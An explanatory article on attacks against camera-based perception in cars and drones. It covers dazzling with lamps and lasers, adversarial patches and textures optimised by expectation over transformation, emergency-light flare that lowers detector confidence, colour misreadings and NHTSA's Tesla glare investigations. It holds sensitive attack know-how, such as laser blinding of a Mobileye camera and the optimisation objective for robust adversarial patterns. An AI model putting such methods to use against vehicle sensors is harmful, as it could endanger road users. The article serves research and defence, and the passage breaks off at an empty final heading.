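# Attacks on camera-based perception: dazzling, camouflage, colour and repeating patterns

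## How a camera system finds objects and distance

Camera-based perception is the part of a driverless car, drone or driver-assistance system that uses images to estimate what objects are present and where they are. (A driver-assistance system warns the driver, or steers and brakes while the driver stays responsible.) It can fail by accident, as in low sun or heavy rain, or because someone deliberately causes it to.

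In *Hacking Driverless Vehicles*, a talk at the hacker conference DEF CON, the security researcher and robotics designer Zoz (2013) described the common sensors of driverless vehicles and how they might fail. The slides of a later talk, *Security Vulnerabilities of Autonomous, Unmanned and Driverless Vehicles*, list four entries for cameras: "easily dazzled", camouflage techniques, colour assumptions and repeating patterns. Zoz distinguished denial, which keeps a sensor from recovering useful data, from spoofing, which makes it deliver a specific false reading. Dazzling is a form of denial, and the other three entries are spoofing.

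The distinction matters because a vehicle can in principle detect that its image is blank and slow down, while a false reading looks like a good one. The two can overlap, because strong light on one part of the image, such as from the flashing lamps of an emergency vehicle, can leave a frame that looks usable but is missing a car.

### From light to pixels

The lens first focuses the scene onto the image sensor, but some light from a bright source scatters between the glass surfaces and spreads over other parts of the picture. Photographers call this flare.

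A camera has a grid of photodiodes behind its lens. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) describes these photodiodes as colour-blind because they register only shades of grey. Manufacturers therefore cover the grid with a mosaic of tiny colour filters, usually red, green and blue in an arrangement called the Bayer pattern. Each photodiode then measures one colour, and the image signal processor, the chip that turns raw readings into a picture, interpolates the other two from neighbouring photodiodes. Car cameras often use variants of this mosaic. *Security of the Image Processing Pipeline for Camera-based Sensing in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) mentions RCCC and RCCB, where C stands for a clear pixel that responds to all colours. Clear pixels collect more light but provide less colour information. An RCCC sensor measures only red and overall brightness,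 so it cannot distinguish green from blue.

Exposure is how long the sensor collects light, and gain is how much the electronics amplify the result. A control loop adjusts both according to the brightness of the scene. If the loop averages brightness over a wide area, one strong lamp can lower the exposure and darken the already dim surroundings in the image.

Every photodiode also saturates, meaning that once it is full, more light does not change its reading. In the processing chain described in *Mobile Computational Photography* (2021), raw values run from 0 to 1 after normalisation. A full photodiode reads 1 whether the light just reached the limit or exceeded it a hundredfold, so any detail above the limit is lost before software processes the image. *AdaptiveISP* (2024), which places an adjustable image processor in front of an object detector, adjusts exposure by multiplying the image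 by 2 to the power p, with p between −3.5 and 3.5, so it can brighten or darken a picture about elevenfold. Darkening a saturated area this way turns it an even dark grey but cannot recover the image of a car that was lost there.

The range of brightness a system can handle depends on its whole design. In *Intel RealSense Stereoscopic Depth Cameras*, Keselman, Woodfill and colleagues varied the exposure of a small depth camera, the R200, from the shortest exposure with the least amplification to the longest with the most. Noise set the limit at the dark end and saturation at the bright end, and the ratio between the two limits was roughly 40. Carmakers often choose sensors with a higher dynamic range for this reason. These sensors saturate at a higher brightness, which makes dazzling harder but not impossible. From here on, dazzling means sending so much light into a camera that part or all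 of the image carries no usable detail.

White balance makes a sheet of paper look white under an orange street lamp. The processor estimates the colour of the light and multiplies the red, green and blue channels by separate gains, which range from about 0.61 to 1.65 in *AdaptiveISP*. The colour of an object in the finished image is therefore an estimate that depends on the estimated colour of the light.

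This processing may not matter much to a detector in daylight. *Soft Prototyping Camera Designs for Car Detection* (2019) compared networks trained on ordinary processed images with networks trained on the unprocessed sensor mosaic, and found that they detected cars about equally well. Changing the brightness curve of the processed images made no significant difference either. The tests covered only cars in daytime, so the result may not hold for a red sign at night. The comparison suggests that a network can learn to work with many ways of rendering a scene, provided that the sensor captured the scene.

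Attackers can also exploit the rolling shutter in many sensors, which exposes rows one after another. A lamp that flickers quickly lights some rows and misses others, so the picture shows stripes. Schneier on Security's *New Attack Against Self-Driving Car AI* describes how fast-flashing diodes can give the red of a stop sign a different shade on each line, until a model no longer recognises the sign. A human driver may notice nothing odd, because the eye does not capture images row by row. A global shutter, which exposes all rows together, removes the stripes within a frame. The R200 has global shutters on the two cameras that measure distance and a rolling shutter on the colour camera beside them.

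### Boxes, scores and the threshold

The finished image goes to an object detector, a model that draws boxes around objects and gives each box a class, such as "car" or "person", and a confidence score from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). A classifier is simpler and assigns one label to the whole image without drawing boxes.

The system then drops every box that scores below a set detection threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and a car normally scores 0.9, an attacker only has to push the score to 0.49 to remove the car from the output. A drop from 0.9 to 0.6 leaves the car in the output, but the same drop would remove a distant car that started at 0.55. A study that reports a fall in average confidence therefore measures something different from a study that counts missing boxes.

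The right threshold depends on the purpose. A low threshold keeps boxes around shadows and reflections, which make a car brake unnecessarily if it acts on them, while a high one discards real pedestrians who are small or half hidden. The vehicle's manufacturer has to balance these errors, and a high setting helps an attacker who wants to hide an object.

Detectors are nonetheless harder to fool than classifiers, so a result obtained on a classifier cannot be assumed to hold for a detector. A detector typically scores many overlapping candidate boxes for each object and keeps the best, so if an attack defeats only that box, the detector uses the next best. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) notes that ShapeShifter, an early attack on detectors, had to succeed in multiple boxes of different scales at once.

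### Distance from two cameras

A box in an image says where an object lies to the left or right, and above or below. It does not give the distance. A stereo camera obtains that from geometry. Two identical cameras look in the same direction from positions a known distance apart, the baseline B. With focal length f, a point at depth Z and sideways position X lands at fX/Z in the left image. The right camera sits B further along, so there the point lands at f(X − B)/Z. Subtract the second from the first and X drops out. What remains is the disparity d, the horizontal shift in pixels of the same point between the two images, and d = fB/Z. Turned round:

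$$Z = \frac{fB}{d}$$

If f is in pixels and B is in metres, Z is in metres. With f = 720 pixels and B = 0.54 m, fB = 388.8. An object at 7 m then has a disparity of 388.8 / 7, or about 55.5 pixels. At 50 m the disparity is only 7.8 pixels.

Small disparities make for poor distances. Keselman and colleagues derive the error by differentiating the formula:

$$|\varepsilon_Z| = \frac{Z^2}{fB}\,|\varepsilon_d|$$

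For a fixed error in disparity, the error in depth grows with the square of the distance. The measured disparity error was about 0.1 pixel for cameras that work without their own projector. In the example above, this gives a depth error of 1.3 cm at 7 m, 64 cm at 50 m and 2.6 m at 100 m. A wider baseline reduces the error. The R200's two cameras are 70 mm apart, and a disparity of one pixel corresponds to a depth of roughly 30 m, compared with 389 m in the example.

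The formula gives the right distance only if the system has matched the same point in both images. Factory calibration and image correction put matching points on the same row, so the system only has to search along that row. The R200 describes each pixel by the 7 × 7 window around it, compares that description with 64 candidate positions in the other image, and keeps the best fit. This fails on a blank wall, where every candidate looks alike, and on a pattern that repeats along the row, where several candidates at different depths match equally well. In the example, a match 20 pixels off would make the object at 7 m appear at 5.1 m or 10.9 m, depending on the direction of the error.

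Stereo systems therefore discard doubtful matches. The R200 checks, among other things, whether matching from left to right agrees with matching from right to left, whether there is enough texture, and whether a second candidate fits nearly as well as the first. Keselman and colleagues showed the camera a scene too close for it to measure, so that any depth value it returned was false. It returned values for 91.3% of the data with the checks off and for 0.5% with the strictest setting. But the strictest setting also reduced the maximum distance at which the camera could measure 95% of a plain wall from 7.0 m to 4.2 m. As with the detection threshold, there is a trade-off, because a system that rejects nearly every false match also loses depth in places where it could have measured it.

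### Distance from one camera

A single camera has no disparity to measure. An object of height H at distance Z appears fH/Z pixels tall, where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 720, a car 1.5 m tall at 20 m and a half-size model of it at 10 m both appear 54 pixels tall, so the camera system cannot distinguish them by geometry.

A network can usually judge distance from a single image because designers train it on many images with known distances. It learns cues that usually go with distance, such as how large a familiar object appears, how high up the image it touches the road, and how lane markings converge. These cues work well on ordinary roads, but they come from the training scenes and may not hold in a new one. A stereo system fails when it matches the wrong points, whatever the object is. A single-camera system can misjudge distance by misreading the scene, and paint that changes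 a car's apparent outline can in principle cause this without a repeating pattern.

### Adversarial examples and who can make them

Everything so far could go wrong by accident. The rest of the vocabulary concerns patterns that somebody has computed.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model get it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a deep network misclassify it. They found the change by searching for whatever most increased the network's error. More surprisingly, the same change often fooled a second network trained on different images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the weakness to the largely linear behaviour of neural networks, in which many tiny changes, each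 pushing the same way, add up to a large one at the output. They argued that this linearity also explains why the same examples fool different networks.

This carrying over is called transfer, and its importance depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker can see inside the target model and compute, for every pixel, which direction of change raises or lowers the output of interest. In a black-box attack, the attacker can't see inside the model but can sometimes send it queries and learn from the scores or labels it returns. NIST reports that the more recent attacks of this kind often need fewer than a thousand queries. An attacker who can't query the model builds or borrows a substitute, computes a pattern against it, and relies on transfer. Someone who sticks a print on a road sign is usually in this position with the cars that drive past. White-box results are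 still useful because they show the upper range of what attacks could do, but they should not be treated as a forecast.

An attacker on a street controls one object, not the whole image, so tiny changes to every pixel are of little use. An adversarial patch is instead a printed pattern, computed against a model, that changes the model's output whenever the patch is in view. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, did not try to make the pattern subtle. In their demonstration, a classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. With the printed patch beside the banana, the classifier's label was "toaster" with 99% confidence.

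They argue that a classifier must choose one label, so it picks the label of the most striking item, and the patch is more striking to the network than any real object. They tried a picture of a real toaster as a control, and it was far less effective. They expected a detector, by contrast, to report a toaster where the patch was, with no effect on the rest of the image. Hiding a person with a patch is harder, because the patch must lower the scores of boxes around an outline much larger than itself.

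Brown and colleagues' printed patch transferred weakly to a third-party recognition app, and had an effect only when it took up a significant fraction of the image. This may be partly because they had not tuned the colours for printing.

### Making a pattern survive the real world

A pattern that works in one exact image tends to stop working when the camera moves. The standard remedy comes from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, and nearly every physical attack with printed patterns owes something to it. Expectation over transformation optimises the pattern over many simulated angles, distances and lightings instead of a single view. With the notation slightly simplified, the attacker looks for

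$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y^* \mid t(x')) - \lambda \,\lVert \mathrm{LAB}(t(x')) - \mathrm{LAB}(t(x)) \rVert_2 \big]$$

The original image or surface texture is x, and the attacker controls only the altered version, x′. A transformation t represents one way the camera might see x′, such as rotated, darker, further away or with camera noise. T is the set of these transformations and how often each occurs, and t(x′) is the picture that reaches the model. P(y* | t(x′)) is the probability the model assigns to y*, the wrong class the attacker wants. E averages the logarithm of this probability over T. The logarithm is very negative when the probability is close to zero, so a pattern that works well from the front but fails from the side gets a low score.

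The second half of the expression keeps the alteration small. LAB is a colour space in which numerical distance roughly follows perceived difference. The double bars measure that distance between the altered and original objects as the camera would see them, and λ sets how heavily it counts. The arg max picks the x′ that makes the whole expression largest. The computer can't average over infinitely many views, so at each step it draws a fresh sample of them, works out which change to x′ would increase the expression on average, makes a small change, and repeats.

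Brown and colleagues made their patch with a variant that averages over background images and positions as well as transformations. It drops the second term, because a patch need not resemble anything. To hide an object from a detector, an attacker can replace the first term with one that falls as the object's confidence score falls.

The best-known result is a 3D-printed turtle with a computed texture. Athalye and colleagues photographed it 100 times from various viewpoints, and a standard classifier labelled it "rifle" in 82 photographs, something else that was wrong in 16, and a turtle in 2. A baseball with a texture meant to produce the label "espresso" got that label in 59 photographs, another wrong label in 31, and the correct one in 10. An attack's success rate is the share of trials or frames in which it has its intended effect, but studies count this differently. The baseball attack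 succeeded 59% of the time if the label had to be "espresso", and 90% if any wrong label counted.

The method guarantees nothing outside the chosen T. A wider collection of views generally needs a stronger and more visible alteration. The turtle's simulated camera distance varied only by a fifth, from 2.5 to 3.0 units, whereas a sign's apparent size grows tenfold as a car approaches from 50 m to 5 m. The experiment was also white-box, against one classifier. Zoz's slides, which cite this work, still describe crafted examples as generally white-box and not reliable under distortion. That was too sweeping for a turtle at close range, but it was a fair description at the time of what an attacker could count on in traffic.

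Each of the four attacks Zoz lists exploits a different assumption. Dazzling breaks the assumption that light from the scene stays within the range the sensor can record. Camouflage, whether a painter or a computer designed it, breaks the assumption that objects look roughly as they did in the training images. Colour attacks rely on the system treating colour in the image as evidence about the object, when it also depends on the lamp, the filters and the white balance. Repeating patterns break the assumption that each point in one stereo image has a single match in the other.

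## Bright light that hides objects

A camera's exposure control can compensate for a bright lamp, but only up to a point. A simple model of one pixel shows where that point lies. Let L be the light that reaches the pixel from its own part of the scene, F the stray light that a lamp elsewhere in the picture scatters onto it, and k the combined effect of exposure and gain. The pixel then reads

$$r = \min\big(1,\; k\,(L + F)\big)$$

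where 1 is a full photodiode. The control loop can lower k only as far as the camera's shortest exposure and lowest gain.

Suppose that at night a road has L = 1 and a car on it has L = 2, in arbitrary units. A lamp on the car's roof adds F = 10 to both. The totals are 11 and 12, so the car is only 9% brighter than the road instead of twice as bright. Lowering k darkens both by the same factor, so it does not restore the contrast. If k is already at its minimum and 11k is still more than 1, both pixels have the value 1 and the car disappears from the image. By day, with L = 100 for the road and 200 for the car, the same lamp raises the totals to 110 and 210, and the car is still almost twice as bright as the road.

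Even without stray light, the lower exposure alone can hide a dimly lit pedestrian at the other side of the picture.

### Lamps in front of a Mobileye camera

In 2015, Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues, in *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors*, tested both effects on a MobilEye C2-270, a driver-assistance system that uses a single camera behind the windscreen to warn of collisions and lane departures. The researchers knew that headlights at night could hide pedestrians or road edges from a camera, a problem they also attributed to Google's driverless car. They wanted to know what an attacker with little money and no knowledge of the camera's inner workings could do on purpose.

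Petit and colleagues pointed a laser and several kinds of cheap lamp at the camera, with a checkerboard as the background. The lamps stood 0.5 to 2 m away, in a dark room and in one lit to 250 lux, about the level of a modestly lit office. To measure the effect, they counted how many pixels had each of 256 shades of grey, once with the light off and once with it on. They then calculated the correlation between these two tonal distributions, which is 1 when they have the same shape and near 0 when they have little in common, as when a picture of mixed greys turns mostly white.

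With a white lamp at full power in the dark room, the correlation was 0.11 at 0.5 m and 0.32 at 2 m. In the lit room, it was 0.40 and 0.93 at the same distances. The lamp changed the picture less when it was further away or the room was brighter, as the pixel model predicts. With the laser, the correlation was 0.15 and the checkerboard was no longer visible. The infrared lamps never blanked the whole image, but Petit and colleagues report that the lamps could still hide an object close to them.

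The measure is crude because a tonal distribution records how many pixels have each shade but not where they are, so it cannot show whether a particular object is still visible. A lamp that only lit up a dark room would also change the distribution. For one infrared lamp at full power in the dark, the correlation fell from 0.61 at 0.5 m to 0.07 at 2 m, as if the lamp had a stronger effect from further away. This does not fit the paper's general statement that the correlation rises with distance.

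Another test measured how the camera responded before its exposure control settled. The experimenters hung a black curtain behind the lamp to make the camera as sensitive as possible, switched the lamp on in one step, and compared each frame with the first. With one infrared lamp at 0.5 m, the correlation dropped from 1 to about 0. The reported blinding time of 5.3 seconds includes the roughly five seconds that the lamp was on, and the image recovered 0.3 seconds after it went out. The result therefore does not mean that a short flash would blind the camera for five seconds. With the laser, the camera never adapted.

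In the only test that involved a vehicle, Petit and colleagues played dashboard footage on a tablet in front of the camera. A simulator supplied a speed of 130 km/h, because the system gives collision warnings only above about 40 km/h. The display showed the vehicle ahead when the laser was off and was blank when it was on. This is better evidence than the correlations, because it shows the product failing at its actual task. However, a tablet is much dimmer than a car in sunlight, which makes the picture easier to overwhelm, and nothing in the room was moving or braking.

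The short distances are the main limit on all these results. Light from a spreading source covers an area that grows with the square of the distance d, so the light arriving at the lens is

$$E = \frac{I}{d^2}$$

where I is the strength of the source in the camera's direction. Petit and colleagues cite this inverse-square law but write that the number of lamps needed grows "exponentially" with distance, which is wrong. To deliver as much light from 50 m as from 2 m, an attacker needs (50/2)², or 625 times the source. If the requirement really grew exponentially, say by doubling with every metre, the factor would be 2⁴⁸, or about 280 trillion. A factor of 625 is a serious obstacle for a cheap lamp, but it is not a physical barrier.

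A lamp further away also occupies fewer pixels, so it hides less of the scene directly and relies more on flare. A laser beam spreads much less and largely avoids the inverse-square problem, but it is hard to aim. In the laboratory the beam was narrower than the camera's lens, and on a road both the attacker and the target may be moving. Petit and colleagues acknowledged this difficulty and expected similar results outdoors, but left outdoor tests to future work.

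They also proposed defences but tested none of them. Several cameras with overlapping views would force an attacker to hit all of them at once. That works against a thin beam but less well against a military dazzler, a laser weapon built to overwhelm eyes and sensors, because its operator can widen the beam to about 12 cm. A second camera also doesn't help if the system uses the pair for stereo vision, because light in the lenses can produce false depth readings instead of a blank image. An infrared-blocking filter would keep out light from the invisible lamps by day, but cameras that use infrared for night vision have to remove it after dark. A lens coating that darkens under intense light would leave the picture unchanged in low light. Each option adds cost or bulk to a part that carmakers want small and cheap.

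### Emergency lights in ordinary traffic

Police cars and ambulances carry powerful flashing lamps and often stop in or beside traffic at night, so a camera can be exposed to bright light without any attacker.

Teslas using the Autopilot driver-assistance system hit about 16 stationary emergency vehicles between 2018 and 2021, according to the WIRED article *Emergency Vehicle Lights Can Screw Up a Car’s Automated Driving System*. After a three-year investigation, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), concluded that Autopilot did not do enough to keep drivers attentive, and the case ended in a large recall of the software. That finding explains why the drivers did not intervene, but it does not explain why the cars did not stop by themselves.

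Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *PaniCar*, examined the object detector as a possible part of the explanation. They recorded cars with emergency lights on the roof using seven driver-assistance cameras: the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3, a front camera from another carmaker, which they call "manufacturer C", and five dashboard products from HP, Pelsee, Azdome, Imagebon and Rexing. They used the cameras only to record, and did all the detection with four widely used public detectors, YOLO, SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN, all trained on the same public collection of everyday photographs.

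In the basic experiment, the Tesla camera filmed a white Honda Civic for 30 seconds, with the lights off for the first half and on for the second. The detectors' confidence scores for the car stayed above 0.9 while the lights were off. After the lights came on, the scores fluctuated, dipping below 0.4 for YOLO, SSD and Faster R-CNN. With a detection threshold of 0.5, these detectors would have missed the car during the dips and detected it again between them.

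In the paper's best-known and more extreme example, SSD scored the car 0.98 in one frame with the lights off and 0.03 in one frame with them on. These frames show how far a score can fall, but not how it behaves on average. The share of frames affected is more informative. Feldman and colleagues used the Azdome camera to film 14 flash patterns, seven from each of two commercial lamps. Faster R-CNN scored the car above 0.9 in 90% of frames with the blue lamp, but below 0.4 in 20% of frames with the red-and-blue lamp. The blue lamp therefore caused almost no loss at any reasonable threshold, while a detector with a threshold of 0.4 would miss the car in a fifth of frames with the red-and-blue lamp. This difference may come from the lamps' strength or pattern rather than their colour, because blue, yellow and red lights all widened the range of scores in a separate test.

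The best evidence that the lamp caused the dips in confidence is a frequency analysis, and it is convincing. The confidence scores rose and fell a little more than once a second, and a light sensor pointed at the lamp measured the same rhythm. The rhythm was absent with the lights off. The researchers attribute the dips to flare, which changes the brightness and colours of the car in the picture. The evidence that the colour change is the mechanism is weaker, because it rests on a comparison of the same two frames that gave scores of 0.98 and 0.03.

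Darkness had the largest effect. A phone camera 5 m from a grey Ford Fiesta filmed ten videos, 15 minutes apart, as daylight faded. Detection confidence stayed high whenever there was enough daylight or the lamps were off. With the lamps on, Faster R-CNN's lowest score was 0.95 in the brightest video and 0.59 in the darkest. The pixel model accounts for this because the lamp adds the same stray light day and night, while the car reflects far less light at night. Even 0.59 would pass a threshold of 0.5, so Faster R-CNN would still have detected the car throughout this test. The size of the effect evidently depends a good deal on the camera, the lamp and the detector.

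The effect also depends on distance. In recordings from 3 to 30 m, the average score was highest at 10 m. Closer in, the lamps saturated much of the image, and further away their glare covered the car, which at 30 m filled only 0.9% of the frame. In the worst frames at 3 m and 30 m, Faster R-CNN did not detect the car at all. The 30 m result is more worrying for driving, but 30 m is still less than the stopping distance on a fast road. A car braking at 8 m/s² from 100 km/h needs about 48 m to stop, not counting reaction time.

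Longer exposures made the swings larger, while higher amplification made them smaller, even though both camera settings brighten the picture. The phone may have shortened its exposure when the amplification went up, but Feldman and colleagues did not test this.

### Why tracking did not cure it

A detector treats each frame separately, but many driver-assistance systems add an object tracker, which links boxes from one frame to the next to follow each vehicle's path. The tracker might bridge a dip in detection lasting a fraction of a second, since a car that was there a moment ago is probably still there.

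Feldman and colleagues tried three public trackers, OC-SORT, DeepSORT and ByteTrack, on the Azdome recording with Faster R-CNN as the detector, but the losses remained. These trackers match new boxes to old ones, so they have little to match when the detector produces no box or only one with a very low score.

The three trackers show that adding standard tracking does not automatically solve the problem, but they do not establish how a production car would behave. A carmaker can set its tracker to keep tracking a vehicle for longer after the last detection. The system would then also keep tracking vehicles that have really gone, and may brake for them. At 100 km/h a car covers about 20 m in one cycle of the lamp, so either choice has consequences.

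### What the experiment says about Tesla

Feldman and colleagues had no access to Tesla's detector. They state in a disclaimer that their findings may differ from the technical causes of the Tesla crashes, and they ask manufacturers to repeat the work on their own systems. Co-author Ben Nassi told WIRED, "I do not claim that I know why Teslas crash into emergency vehicles." He added that he did not know whether the weakness still existed.

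Tesla began to remove radar from its cars only in mid-2021, so at least the earlier crashes involved cars that had it. Radar does not depend on visible light, and the paper lists its failure to detect the parked vehicles as something that needs an explanation. Camera flare could have contributed to those crashes, but it can't fully explain them.

The researchers reported their results to NHTSA and the manufacturers. NHTSA replied that it knew of some driver-assistance systems that had not responded appropriately when emergency lights were flashing in the driving path, but it did not name a cause. Tesla replied that it appreciated the information, but that its bug bounty, which pays people who report security flaws, did not cover hostile changes to the environment. Tesla therefore treated the matter as an attack, although the crashes that prompted the research involved ordinary emergency vehicles.

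### Cleaning the picture or retraining the detector

An obvious repair is to remove the flare before the detector receives the image, and networks for this already exist. Their developers judge them by picture quality. A common measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which for pixel values between 0 and 1 is

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{1}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

The mean squared error (MSE) is the average, over all pixels, of the squared difference between the cleaned picture and a flare-free one. A lower MSE means a closer match.

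Feldman and colleagues ran four of these methods on YouTube videos of emergency vehicles and passed the results to two detectors, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. Compared with untreated video, one of the eight combinations of method and detector raised the average confidence, by 0.01, one left it unchanged, and six lowered it. A likely reason is that the quality measure averages over the whole picture, so a network can score well by cleaning the sky and the road while blurring the outline of a car that fills 1% of the frame. Where the sensor has saturated, the network can only fill in plausible detail.

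The methods were also slow. At 30 frames per second, a system has 33 milliseconds to process each frame, including detection. The fastest method took 12 to 19 milliseconds, depending on the graphics card, and the other three took 40 to 167 milliseconds.

The researchers' own repair is called Caracetamol, a pun on paracetamol. It has four parts:

1. A denoiser, a network that removes the effect of emergency lights from the frame. The researchers trained it together with a network that does the reverse, using about 1,000 pictures with such lights and 1,000 without. The pictures did not have to show the same scenes.
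2. A copy of the car's detector, retrained on driving pictures that include about 27,500 night scenes with artificial emergency lights added. It works on the cleaned frame.
3. The original detector, which works on the untouched frame so that the system keeps whatever it would have found anyway.
4. A combiner, which merges the two sets of boxes.

The table gives the average confidence for cars in the YouTube videos, as measured by Feldman and colleagues. The retrained detectors were trained on pictures in which a simple script had drawn lights.

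| Treatment | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Best of the four existing flare removers | 0.51 | 0.59 | not tested |
| Caracetamol's denoiser alone | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Retrained detector alone | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Denoiser and retrained detector | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.56 |

For YOLOv3, neither retraining nor the denoiser did much alone, but together they raised the average score from 0.50 to 0.71. The lowest score rose from 0.18 to 0.59, so every detection passed a threshold of 0.5, compared with about half before. However, the share of scores above 0.8 fell from 24% to 7%, so a carmaker with a strict threshold would have been worse off. For Faster R-CNN, retraining alone produced almost all of the gain. SSD improved only slightly with both steps and got worse with retraining alone. The denoiser alone never helped, which fits the failure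 of the existing flare removers. The gains seem to depend on training the detector on pictures like the ones it will receive.

The denoiser seems to slow a single detector only modestly. On the slower of two graphics cards, it added 5 milliseconds to the 21 that YOLOv3 takes, which reduced the rate from 47 to 38 frames per second. Faster R-CNN slowed from 31 to 27 frames per second. The full design, however, runs two detectors. If both were YOLOv3 and ran one after the other on the same card, each frame would take about 47 milliseconds, which would reduce the rate to 21 frames per second. Running them in parallel would avoid the delay but would need more computing power in the car.

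A larger gap is that the evaluation measures only the confidence of detections and does not count false boxes. Retraining can raise a detector's confidence scores for reflections as well as real cars, and only a count of false boxes would reveal this. The YouTube collection also supplied the pictures of emergency lights used to train the denoiser, so the test resembled the training data more than images from a new road would.

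Fast flicker can draw coloured stripes across a rolling-shutter image, so an attacker may be able to use light to add an adversarial pattern to Caracetamol's input. Feldman and colleagues rule this out too quickly when they argue that emergency lights cannot carry such a pattern. Their experiments support Caracetamol as a partial fix for an accidental fault, but they did not test it against light designed to defeat it.

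### Tesla's Full Self-Driving in glare and fog

If a camera can't be protected from every bright light, the car should at least recognise that its picture is bad and warn the driver in time. NHTSA is now examining whether Tesla's cars do this when using Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras to detect the road ahead.

NHTSA opened the investigation on 17 October 2024, after four reported crashes. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) estimated that 2.4 million vehicles had the system and described the suspected fault as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. Its opening summary, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal, and lists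 six more recent incidents for review. It narrows the suspected fault to the software that should detect when the cameras' view has deteriorated and alert the driver.

Tesla introduced that software in mid-2021, when it began to drop radar. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare, fog or dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

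Unlike the two laboratory studies, these nine crashes happened on real roads. They show that a car can keep driving when its view deteriorates, which is what makes dazzling dangerous in practice. The crash rate can't be calculated, because NHTSA gives no mileage driven in glare or fog. The true number of crashes may also be higher, because Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all such crashes consistently. The crashes also have different causes. Fog scatters light between the car and the object, while glare from a low sun scatters it in the lens or saturates the sensor, so a remedy for one may do nothing for the other.

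Tesla began work on an update to the warning software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. Tesla's own analysis was that the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

Tesla has said publicly, including on an earnings call in April 2025, that it developed "direct photon-counting", which it claims eliminates the degradation that glare causes, as NHTSA noted when it closed the first stage. If this means that the network uses the sensor's raw readings, it could preserve detail that the image processor would otherwise discard. It could not recover detail where the sensor had saturated or where fog had blocked the view.

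On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla further questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), again about whether FSD detects reduced visibility and alerts the driver with enough time to respond. According to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), the request has 24 parts and asks for an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". The document's conclusions can't be inferred from its title, though the title is suggestive given Tesla's decision to remove radar. The answers were due on 12 August, but on 6 August NHTSA gave Tesla more time for some of them, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), so the investigation was still open that month.

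## Colour as evidence, and coloured light as an attack

Coloured light can make a car misread an image that is still sharp, whereas a bright lamp removes information from the image. The attack is possible because a few decisions in traffic depend on colour, which the car's other sensors can't check. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, can detect a traffic light, but only a camera can tell whether it is red.

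### A car that learned the colour of the road

Stanley, a driverless car from Stanford University, won the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, a desert race organised by the US military's research agency. Its lasers could measure the ground only a short way ahead, which limited its safe speed. *Self-supervised Monocular Road Detection in Desert Terrain* (Dahlkamp, Kaehler and colleagues, 2006) describes how a camera extended that range. The lasers found a drivable patch just in front of the car, and the software used the colours of that patch in the camera image, rather than a stored model, to recognise road. It counted anything further ahead with similar colours as road.

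The software summarised the patch as a few clusters of colour. Each cluster has a mean colour μ and a covariance Σ, which describes how much the red, green and blue values vary within it and how they vary together. The distance of a pixel with colour x from the cluster is

$$D = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

The pixel counts as road if D is small enough for at least one well-established cluster. The formula scales the distance by the covariance, so a wider range of colours counts as road on a gravel track with many shades than on smooth tarmac.

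The model updates as the car drives. If a new cluster resembles a stored one, the two merge, and their means are averaged, weighted by each cluster's pixel count. If a new cluster doesn't resemble any stored one, it replaces the stored cluster with the least evidence. Old evidence loses weight over time. The model can therefore follow slow changes in the light and pick up a new surface soon after the lasers have measured it.

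It is weakest before the lasers reach the new surface. *Stanley: The Robot that Won the DARPA Grand Challenge* (Thrun et al., 2006) shows the car approaching drivable grass from a paved surface. The model did not classify the grass as road until the car had moved onto it. The team therefore let the camera influence the car's speed but not its steering, so the usual result of this error was an unnecessary slowdown. The opposite error is more dangerous, because a ditch or boulder of the same colour as the track can look drivable from a distance. Zoz's list of camera weaknesses includes "colour assumptions", which fits both errors.

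### A yellow moon

In July 2021 a Tesla driver posted a widely reported video in which his car's display kept showing amber traffic lights on an open road. The system was misclassifying a low yellow moon as a traffic light, and the driver said the car kept trying to slow down.

The moon had roughly the right colour, shape and size to be mistaken for a yellow traffic light. It looks yellow near the horizon because its light passes through more air, which scatters away much of the blue. It spans about half a degree of the sky, as much as a traffic lamp 20 cm wide at about 22 m or a 30 cm lamp at 33 m. It differed from a real lamp over time, because a lamp's apparent size doubles when the car halves its distance to the lamp, while the moon's stays the same.

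One driver's video shows that colour can mislead a camera without an attack, but it can't establish how often this happened or which part of Tesla's software was responsible.

### Changing every colour at once

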